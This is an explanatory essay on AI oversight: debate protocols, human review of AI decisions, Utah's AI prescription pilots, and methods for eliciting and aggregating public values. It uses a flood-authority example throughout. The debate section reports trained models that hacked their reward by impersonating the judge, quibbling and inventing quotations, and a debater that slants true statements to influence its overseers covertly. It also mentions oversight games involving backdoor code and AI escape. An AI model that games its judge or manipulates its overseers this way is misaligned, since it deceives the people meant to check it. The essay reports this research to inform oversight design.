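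In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested using several judges. Carro and colleagues found support for this suggestion. When they combined the judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate produced no further gain. A board could therefore ask its members to record their verdicts before they discuss the case.

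Skilled rhetoric can still sway a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence to support either a true or a false accusation. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The experiment included only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a system to win debates would reward it for finding techniques that work.

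None of these studies tested the halving procedure. The debaters exchanged a few short speeches, and the judge then chose between the two answers as a whole. The experiments therefore show how people respond to opposing arguments, but not how well they do when a debate leaves them one small item to check.

### AI judges

Human judges are too slow for most training, so developers would often use a weaker AI model instead. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help such judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

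Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation, based on tests of five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and in the debates a critic said whether it agreed. Adding the critic helped the weaker model judge answers in three of the pairs, where it accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an authority could test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its objections. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough for tasks like these.

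Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers.

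The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble, because it was rewarded more for winning. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training would probably teach models to exploit the judge. They have not yet tested the method on questions without checkable answers, where it is most needed.

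### A wider gap in ability

All these results depend on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as that gap grows. They had many models play four games against each other and measured the gap using Elo, the chess rating system. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. The estimates assume the best available chain of oversight, in which a trusted model may check a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next.

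| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would also succeed half the time. More encouragingly, better judges did better on the main set of questions, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The percentages come from lines fitted to the results of models that are now old and that misbehaved only because they were instructed to. These percentages don't predict how a board of people would do against a current model, and they give no reason to assume that debate will keep working as the gap widens.

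### Disputes without a checkable last step

Many disputes about a flood scheme end in something a person can check, such as a supplier's quote, a surveyed height or a clause in a contract, but others don't. Suppose two systems disagree about whether the farmland scheme will still protect the town in 2060. They narrow the dispute to the height of the embankment, then to the largest flood it must hold back, and finally to which of two rainfall projections is right. The engineer can't look that up. The debate is still useful, because the board now knows that the whole disagreement depends on the choice of projection. The board can ask for a scheme that works under both, as a guarantee based on a credal set would require.

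Forecasts also combine many pieces of weak evidence, and a critic can make any single piece look bad. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated its confidence. They acknowledge that people often find such arguments hard to judge. They would also reward a debater for showing that nobody can answer a question with confidence. The board would need to apply that rule carefully, because debates would be useless if debaters could always win by claiming that the answer is unknown.

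A debater can influence the board in other ways even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can usually win with many different sets of accurate statements, and can choose a set that also serves another purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater can bias its estimates slightly without hurting its chance of winning, and these biases can convey more information about an unrelated question with every round. For example, a system could win an argument about drainage costs using only true examples of farmers who neglected their ditches. The board would get the right figure, but it would also think less of the farmers just before voting on whose land to flood. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent slant over several rounds, which limits this strategy but not every way of passing on information.

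When the board weighs flooded barns against flooded houses, the last step is a value judgment about how many barns count as much as one house. The 2023 protocol could predict how many people would accept a given exchange rate, and raters could confirm the prediction, but that wouldn't make the rate fair to the farmers. The two systems can argue over the rate without saying anything false, so the critic may have no lie to expose, and the more persuasive system could win on rhetoric alone. The board would do better to end the debate once only the rate is in dispute, and set the rate itself after hearing from the people on both sides of the river.

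## How well do human reviewers catch mistakes?

After a flood, an AI system reads 1,000 compensation claims and recommends paying or refusing each one. It gets 20 of them wrong. An official at the river authority then reviews all 1,000, catches half of the mistakes, and wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 good recommendations. The number of wrong decisions is now

20 − 10 + 0.05 × 980 = 59

The review has almost tripled the number of errors, even though the official agreed with 95% of the good recommendations. Good recommendations outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so rejecting just 5% of them added more errors than there were to begin with, and only about one in six of the official's corrections is right.

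Suppose that the AI is wrong on a share *e* of cases, and that the reviewer catches a share *c* of those mistakes and overturns a share *f* of the good recommendations. Review reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The same official would be useful alongside a worse AI system:

| AI mistakes per 1,000 claims | Mistakes the official misses | Mistakes the official adds | Wrong decisions after review |
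|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 60 | 30 | 47 | 77 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The official reduces errors when the AI is wrong on more than about 9% of claims. If the AI is wrong on only 2%, an official who catches half its mistakes must overturn fewer than about 1% of its correct recommendations to reduce errors overall. A review that helped when the authority first bought the system could therefore start adding more errors than it removes after an upgrade makes the AI more accurate, even if the officials work as before.

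Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the recommendations were for gate movements, a wrong approval might flood a street, while a wrong rejection might cause an hour's delay. The review would then prevent ten dangerous movements but cause 49 delays, which is worthwhile if a dangerous movement is more than 4.9 times as bad as a delay. The trade-off is less favourable for compensation claims, because refusing a valid claim can badly hurt a family.

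### What the experiments found

The best overall evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

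Much depended on which one was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. Two of the tasks gave opposite results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people working with an AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were the stronger of the two, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

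AI has improved greatly since June 2023, so it probably now outperforms people on more of the tasks that organisations want people to review. If the old pattern still holds, human review would reduce accuracy on those tasks too. The old experiments alone are not enough to conclude this, because current models can answer a reviewer's questions and revise their work. The results also varied widely, and many participants were students or online workers rather than experienced officials.

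Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its recommendation and having it state its confidence, did not significantly improve the performance of human-AI combinations. The type of task mattered more. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. The river authority might therefore benefit more from having engineers and AI draft a flood scheme together than from having engineers approve finished recommendations.

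Pooling diagnoses from people and AI models gave better results in medicine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and models were more accurate than people or models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Pooling doesn't let one person overrule everyone else. In the compensation example, the official's false alarms did so much damage because each one changed a decision.

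### Too much trust, and uneven trust

Reviewers often make mistakes because of automation bias, a tendency to rely on an automated system instead of examining the case. They may miss problems the system does not flag, or follow its recommendations despite contrary evidence. For example, a duty engineer may fail to notice rising water because the system gave no alert, or may release water as recommended despite a contradictory gauge reading.

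*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In London, for instance, police officers checking matches from a live facial-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

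Reviewers who override the algorithm may not improve its decisions. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

In a related pattern called selective adherence, people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In experiments with predictions about teachers' performance, participants showed no automation bias when other evidence contradicted the prediction. But they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

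An official at the river authority who suspects farmers of exaggerating might accept every recommendation to refuse a farmer's claim but carefully check recommendations to refuse townspeople's claims. The official's overall accuracy might still look respectable. To find the problem, the authority would have to compare how often officials overturn similar recommendations for each group.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Much of the other evidence concerns risk scores and facial recognition, and may not apply to a general-purpose model that writes a reasoned report. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) found in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that 41% of the papers they sampled drew broader conclusions than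 the system under study could support.

Green's main worry is that requiring a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that people can oversee the algorithm as proposed, and then to submit that evidence for public approval. The river authority could gather such evidence by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong into an official's normal work. If the official caught 100 out of 200, the true catch rate would probably lie between 43% and 57%. The authority would also need to count how many good recommendations the official overturned. Too many planted mistakes at once would make officials more alert than usual, so the authority would have to spread them over several months.

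### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the work that AI helps to do from the work of overseeing it. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the people who use it, and the rules and organisation around them. The oversight layer has its own task, people, tools and organisation. One person can have a role in both. The duty engineer who uses the AI's forecast to plan a release belongs to the task layer, but when she rejects a faulty forecast and reports it, she is also doing oversight.

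The framework divides oversight further by what people watch and what they can change:

| Kind of oversight | At the river authority |
|---|---|
| Real-time | The duty engineer stops or changes a single release |
| Systemic | A hydrologist notices that forecasts have run low all winter and has the model retrained |
| Compliance | An inspector finds that releases have broken the dam's licence and requires a change |

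This separation matters because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't recognise some mistakes. Each forecast in a wet winter may look plausible, even though the season's record shows that nearly all of them were too low. A hydrologist with that record can correct the cause once, so the engineer doesn't have to overturn forecasts night after night.

Gaube and colleagues analyse what people need to notice a problem and act on it. Suppose an AI system sends a gate schedule to the duty engineer as a storm approaches. She needs some information from outside the AI system, such as the raw gauge readings, and a display that makes discrepancies easy to see. She also needs time to check that the schedule is right, which she won't have if the gates move in four minutes.

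Her skill may fade if the AI plans every release. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because using AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The authority could have engineers plan some releases themselves each month, which would take staff time but keep them in practice. Even engineers who stay in practice may miss mistakes if the AI is wrong only once in 50 cases, because people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods.

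The engineer also needs a motive to object. A target for the number of schedules she approves per shift would reward her for agreeing quickly. So would a manager who blamed her for unnecessary delays but blamed the software for bad schedules she let through. Finally, she needs the power to intervene, which means permission to stop the schedule and a safe alternative, such as the cautious fixed schedule.

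Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They didn't measure whether using the template helped reviewers catch more mistakes.

The framework also distinguishes three aims for human oversight: taking over when the system fails, finding and correcting its errors, and achieving better results with the AI than either would alone. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found concern the third and most demanding aim. They don't show that an engineer would be unable to take over when the forecasting system crashes. An authority that needs only this kind of backup could stop asking her to approve every schedule and use the time for emergency drills.

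Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to oversee systems of many interacting AI agents in real time. Designers would then have to limit in advance what the agents can do, as the guard program does for the reservoir.

### Which cases should people review?

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. There is therefore little experimental evidence on other designs, but arithmetic can show what each would require. The table uses the same 1,000 claims and an official with the same catch and false-alarm rates.

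| Design | Claims that an official reads | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 20 |
| Review of every claim | 1,000 | 59 |
| Review of every claim, but a second official must agree before a recommendation is overturned | 1,000, and 59 of them twice | About 17 |
| Review of a random sample of 100 | 100 | About 24 |
| Review of 100 claims that the AI marks as uncertain, if they include 16 of its mistakes | 100 | About 16 |

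Requiring a second signature removes most of the false alarms, because two officials rarely reject the same good recommendation by chance, but it also loses half of the correct objections. The figure of 17 depends on the officials judging independently. A badly written claim could mislead both of them, and a junior official may hesitate to disagree with a senior one.

A random sample is a poor way to correct individual mistakes, since a tenth of the claims contains on average only two of the mistakes. Its purpose is to measure how often the system goes wrong and whether that rate is changing. The authority could have several people study each sampled claim carefully and use the results to fix the system.

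Sending uncertain claims to an official works well in the table because 16% of those claims are wrong, which is above the 9% at which this official starts to help. If the AI's doubts were no better than chance, the 100 claims would contain about two mistakes, and the result would match that of the random sample. The official may also find the uncertain claims harder to check than the rest. Under this design, no person sees the mistakes that the AI makes confidently, so the authority would still need to have a random sample of the other claims checked.

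Alternatively, officials could record their own decision before they see the AI's. This protects them from automation bias and keeps them in practice. Suppose an official working alone is wrong on 8% of claims, independently of the AI. The two would disagree on about 97 of the 1,000 claims, including all but one or two of the AI's 20 mistakes. Someone would still have to settle the disagreements, and the AI would save no labour on the official's step, because the official would decide every claim from scratch. The authority could reserve this design for a few important decisions, such as whether to open the gates fully.

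The authority can also divide a task beforehand and give each part to a person or AI, whichever does it better. For example, AI could measure the flooded area from photographs while an official visits the farm to assess the damage. Only three of the 106 experiments tested such a fixed division. On average, the combination did slightly better than people or AI alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

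### Utah loosens review in stages

Utah is trying a mixture of these designs in medicine. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added two other AI pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans.

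Only the first stage contains a human checkpoint. From the 101st patient on, a patient may already be using the wrong cream by the time a physician reviews the decision. That may be acceptable for acne creams, and the later review can still lead to a correction for that patient and improve the system for others.

The early stages give limited evidence about rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Both figures are upper limits at 95% confidence, and they assume that physicians notice every serious mistake and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

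A weekly sample can also be slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose an update makes 5% of prescriptions wrong and a physician checks 20 a week. The sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong prescription. If the physician recognises only half of the wrong ones, the chance of noticing the fault in the first week is 40%.

An earlier Utah pilot allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing a treatment plan. These limits don't depend on a reviewer's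 attention, so they still protect patients after most of the human review has ended.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns of scope creep, in which people approve one limited use of AI and soon find they have allowed far more than they intended. Utah has since allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. Evidence from one pilot doesn't automatically apply to the next, because a system that chooses acne creams well may still miss a dangerous reaction to an antidepressant.

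The river authority could copy the staged approach for its daily releases, but it should not rely on a total count of days, because a hundred approvals in a dry summer are almost no evidence of how the system behaves in a storm. It could count days of dry weather, ordinary rain and storms separately, and relax review only for conditions in which the system has a good record. It would also need a rule for returning to full review, for instance after a software update or when a sample contains more than a set number of mistakes.

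### What accuracy scores leave out

These comparisons measure people against an answer researchers already know, but many public decisions have no such answer. Green explains that officials who apply policy to individuals, such as judges and social workers, have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. Those duties conflict, and there is no formula for balancing them. The laws these officials apply often have several goals, and fixed rules can't anticipate every situation.

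Suppose a farmer's claim arrives two days late because the flood washed out her road. The AI system applies the deadline and recommends refusal, but an official who knows the road pays the claim. If the authority scores its staff against the written rule, the override counts as a false alarm, although many residents would call it the right decision. If someone asked the official in the opening example for the reasons behind overturning 49 good recommendations, some of those decisions might also seem right.

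This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it doesn't justify every override. An official who misreads a flood map contributes no local knowledge, and the judges who detained more defendants were also using their discretion. The authority can tell good overrides from bad ones by requiring officials to record which fact or circumstance the AI system missed. Other staff can then check whether the road was closed, and whether farmers and townspeople get the same leniency. If many late claims have good excuses, the authority can change the deadline for everyone.

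Vaccaro and colleagues add that average accuracy can hide rare and very harmful mistakes. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if she reliably catches the release that would flood a school. The authority would have to test her on such cases specifically, because a good overall score doesn't show that she catches them.

People also care who decides. Green cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than human decisions, and felt dehumanised when algorithms evaluated them. A resident may accept a refusal more readily from an official who has listened to her, but an official with two minutes per claim and no authority to change the result gives her only the appearance of a hearing. Instead of rereading all 1,000 recommendations, the authority's staff could visit flooded farms and hear disputed claims, where they would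 learn things the AI system has no record of.

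## Who decides what the system should aim for?

Suppose the river authority proves that its release policy keeps the yearly risk of flooding in the town below 1%, but the policy does this by flooding the same farms six times a year. The proof is still valid because the specification covers only the town. The authority can add a limit for the fields, but somebody has to decide how often a field may flood, because no hydrological model can determine that.

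The 1% limit is a choice of the same kind. A stricter limit might require the authority to keep the reservoir emptier, so farms and households would run short of water more often in August. Whoever sets the limit decides how much some people give up to protect others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disagreement about how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but adds that people accept procedures, such as voting, for managing it.

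Kidney allocation in the United States shows how a reasonable-looking specification can fail. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the early 2000s that took account of patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they stood to gain. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. After a 20-year process that included public consultations, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it.

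A single limit can also hide differences that people care about. Accidents that kill one person every ten years and accidents that kill 100 people every thousand years both cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year. The nuclear and aviation industries therefore use societal risk curves, which show how often accidents of each size or larger may happen. If people in a valley dread a single large disaster more, they could draw a curve that permits an accident that kills one person every ten years but forbids one that kills 100 people every thousand years.

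An authority that calculates a risk of 1.3% before setting a threshold may be tempted to declare 1.5% acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that people define the threshold first, and suggests that regulators could impose thresholds while letting companies decide how to meet them. For now, AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that they have set the capability levels that trigger extra precautions ad hoc and with limited justification.

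### Helping people state what they want

Elicitation means helping people express their goals precisely enough for others to use them. In her 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann asks for AI tools that do this even when the relevant knowledge is unspoken or spread among several people.

The farmers' union might begin with a rule that no field should flood more than once in five years. An AI model turns the rule into a formula and presents two cases. In one, a pasture floods twice in January and recovers by spring. In the other, a wheat field floods once, in August, and the farmer loses the crop. The rule allows only the second case, but the farmers would much prefer the first. They change the rule to limit summer floods more strictly than winter floods. The model then presents a third case, a flood in late March when lambs are in the fields, and the farmers revise the rule again.

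The weakness is that the model chooses the cases. If it showed only floods that did little damage, the farmers might agree to a limit they would later regret. The union could reduce this danger by having a second model or its own members look for cases the first model left out.

Designers cannot ask every resident about every case, so they also use language models to predict people's answers. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) tested such predictions on views about abortion. GPT-4o received each person's written answers and ratings of four statements, then predicted their rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Predictions this accurate could help the authority decide which questions to ask, but they are a poor substitute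 for asking the family whose field would flood.

### The Habermas Machine

A group also has to find out what its members can agree on. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for this purpose, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing it with 5,734 people in the UK.

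Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Instead of talking to each other directly, each member privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings. The members then ranked the winning drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the top one. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, and the members voted again.

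To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The comparison covered only first drafts, because the human mediators couldn't revise theirs. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

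Members preferred the revised statements to the first versions in about two-thirds of cases. The criticisms helped, since revisions that used them did better than revisions by a machine that wasn't given them. Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change.

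Mediation may bring people together by wearing down the minority. The researchers estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. In a separate virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population met for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that such bodies normally hear, and the machine doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that designers would need separate systems to inform participants. If everyone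 in the valley wrongly believed that the dam could hold any storm, the machine could express that belief very well without correcting it.

### Later trials

A later Google DeepMind study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), had less success with live discussion. It asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations between charities after five-minute text chats. The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The second compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator, and neither style significantly increased agreement.

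Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, but neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, although overall agreement stayed the same. Participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where these shifts occurred. So if the authority used such a facilitator, residents' satisfaction would not show that the facilitator had been neutral.

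These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. The Habermas Machine was specially trained, collected opinions in private and gave people time to write, while the later facilitators were general-purpose models that joined a short chat. Participants in the later study also knew that agreement would give their group more influence over the donations, so a facilitator may have had little to add.

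*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding use so far, which took place during a war. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. The organisers picked out statements with support on all sides, a language model combined them into clearer ones, and human experts reviewed the results before a final vote. Every final statement, including five addressed to world leaders, had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side.

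One of the selection methods ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Suppose nine in ten of the valley's residents are townspeople and the rest are farmers. Statement A has the support of 95% of townspeople and 40% of farmers, and statement B has 70% and 72%. Statement A wins an ordinary vote, with about 90% support against 70%. Ranking by the least supportive group favours B, because its lowest support is 70% and A's is 40%. The method prevents the larger group from winning by numbers alone, but somebody has to decide which groups count.

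Konya and colleagues present the project as a case study, not a controlled experiment, so nobody knows how much the AI contributed. The participants already worked for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

### A guarantee for representation

Sometimes no single statement can cover a real disagreement. Fish and colleagues instead propose a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. Their method, generative social choice, combines a language model with a mathematical guarantee about who is represented.

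Let *n* be the number of participants and *k* the number of statements. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, requires a way to match every participant to one statement on the slate, with *n*/*k* participants per statement (rounded up or down). Under this matching, there must be no group of participants, possible statement and rating level *θ* (theta) for which all of the following are true:

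1. The group has at least *n*/*k* members.
2. Every member rates the possible statement at *θ* or higher.
3. Every member rates their matched statement below *θ*.

With 1,000 residents and five statements, the guarantee covers groups of 200 or more. If 200 residents would all rate some statement "excellent", at least one of them, though not necessarily all, must be matched to a statement they rate as highly. A group of 150 farmers who agree among themselves isn't covered unless enough other residents share their view. With ten statements, the threshold falls to 100, so the choice of summary length can determine whether the farmers are covered.

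The method builds the slate one statement at a time. The language model first looks for the statement that 200 residents can all rate as highly as possible. The method matches that statement to the 200 who like it best, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the other 800. Fish and colleagues proved that the resulting slate always meets the guarantee if the model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement and always find the best possible statement for a group of a given size.

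Real models do neither task perfectly. The 86.7% figure concerns the first task, and nobody can measure performance on the second directly because nobody knows the best possible statement. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. If a model could process only 160 of the 1,000 residents' opinions at a time, no method could guarantee a representative five-statement slate for every conceivable pattern of opinion. Fish and colleagues think real opinions are orderly enough to avoid this problem. They proved that if so, random samples are very likely to be enough, and the sample size doesn't have to grow with the population.

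In August 2024, the researchers used the method to summarise 100 Americans' views on abortion in five statements. A second group of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximise the average rating. In this group, 84 people felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 when GPT-4o wrote five statements without the method. The advantage is small, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the five statements met the guarantee, since that would require comparing them with every possible statement.

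The theorem gives no guarantee when the model makes mistakes, but *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) develops a version whose guarantee weakens gradually. It allows for errors in predicted ratings and for generated statements that are too short or less popular than the best ones. As these errors grow, a group must be larger to have a claim, and its members must more strongly prefer the missing statement to their own. This version also limits the slate's total length and gives each viewpoint space in proportion to its support. It did better than four simpler methods on four collections of drug reviews and opinions about city improvements.

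*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called generative social choice the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation, but noted that every such tool enforces one particular account of representation. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose a different guarantee for cases where a group needs a single statement. They object that the Habermas Machine's voting rule can let a slight majority override everyone else, although it didn't usually do so in the experiments. They would give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group with 30% of the votes could block any statement if all its members preferred more than 70% of the possible statements to it. So far, they have tested the idea only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people.

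### Bargaining over the plans

The board can learn what people want from a slate, but the authority can build only one flood scheme. davidad's architecture would leave the choice of scheme to a bargaining solver. The solver could, for example, use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together the parties' gains over the status quo and picks the scheme with the largest product.

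Suppose the farmers and the townspeople each score three plans by how much better off they would be than they are now. In the last two columns, the townspeople's scores are multiplied by ten, as if they had switched from a 10-point scale to a 100-point one.

| Plan | Farmers' gain | Townspeople's gain | Sum | Product | Sum, town × 10 | Product, town × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 90 |
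| Second | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 44 | 160 |
| Third | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 61 | 60 |

The first plan has the highest sum on the original scale and the third plan has the highest on the new one, although nobody's wishes have changed. The second plan has the highest product on both scales, because changing the scale multiplies every product by ten. This is a big advantage, since no instrument can measure whether one point of a farmer's satisfaction equals one point of a townsperson's. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call such comparisons questionable and warn that people could exploit them by exaggerating.

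Nash's rule still requires a good deal of information and agreement. The parties must first agree on the status quo. Suppose the authority has already promised to repair the farmers' embankment, and 3 points of the farmers' gain under each plan come from that repair. If the promise counts as part of the status quo, their gains fall to 6, 1 and −2. The products for the first two plans are now 6 and 4, and the third plan is ruled out because it leaves the farmers worse off. The first plan now wins, so a dispute over an old promise can change the result, although a change of scale cannot.

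The parties must also agree on who counts as a party. If the townspeople negotiated as four neighbourhoods with identical gains, the three products would be 9, 1,024 and 1,296, and the third plan would be chosen.

The result also depends on honest scores. Multiplying every score by ten would not change which plan wins, but the townspeople could change the winner by claiming gains of 0.5, 1 and 6. The products would then be 4.5, 4 and 6, and the third plan would again win. Rankings are harder to distort in this way, but they omit how strongly people feel.

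Finally, the parties have to decide whether to allow a lottery. A draw with a 54% chance of the first plan and a 46% chance of the third would give average gains of about 5.3 and 3.3. The product is about 17.6, higher than the second plan's 16, so Nash's rule would select the draw. But people may refuse to decide by lottery whose land floods.

### ARIA's research on acceptable risk

ARIA treated these questions as part of its safety programme. In October 2024, it offered £3.4 million for research on how the public should influence the specifications of verified AI systems. It wanted ways for people to deliberate about acceptable risk, bargaining methods for differences that discussion can't resolve, and ways to find out which societal risk curves people would accept. The solutions didn't have to use AI.

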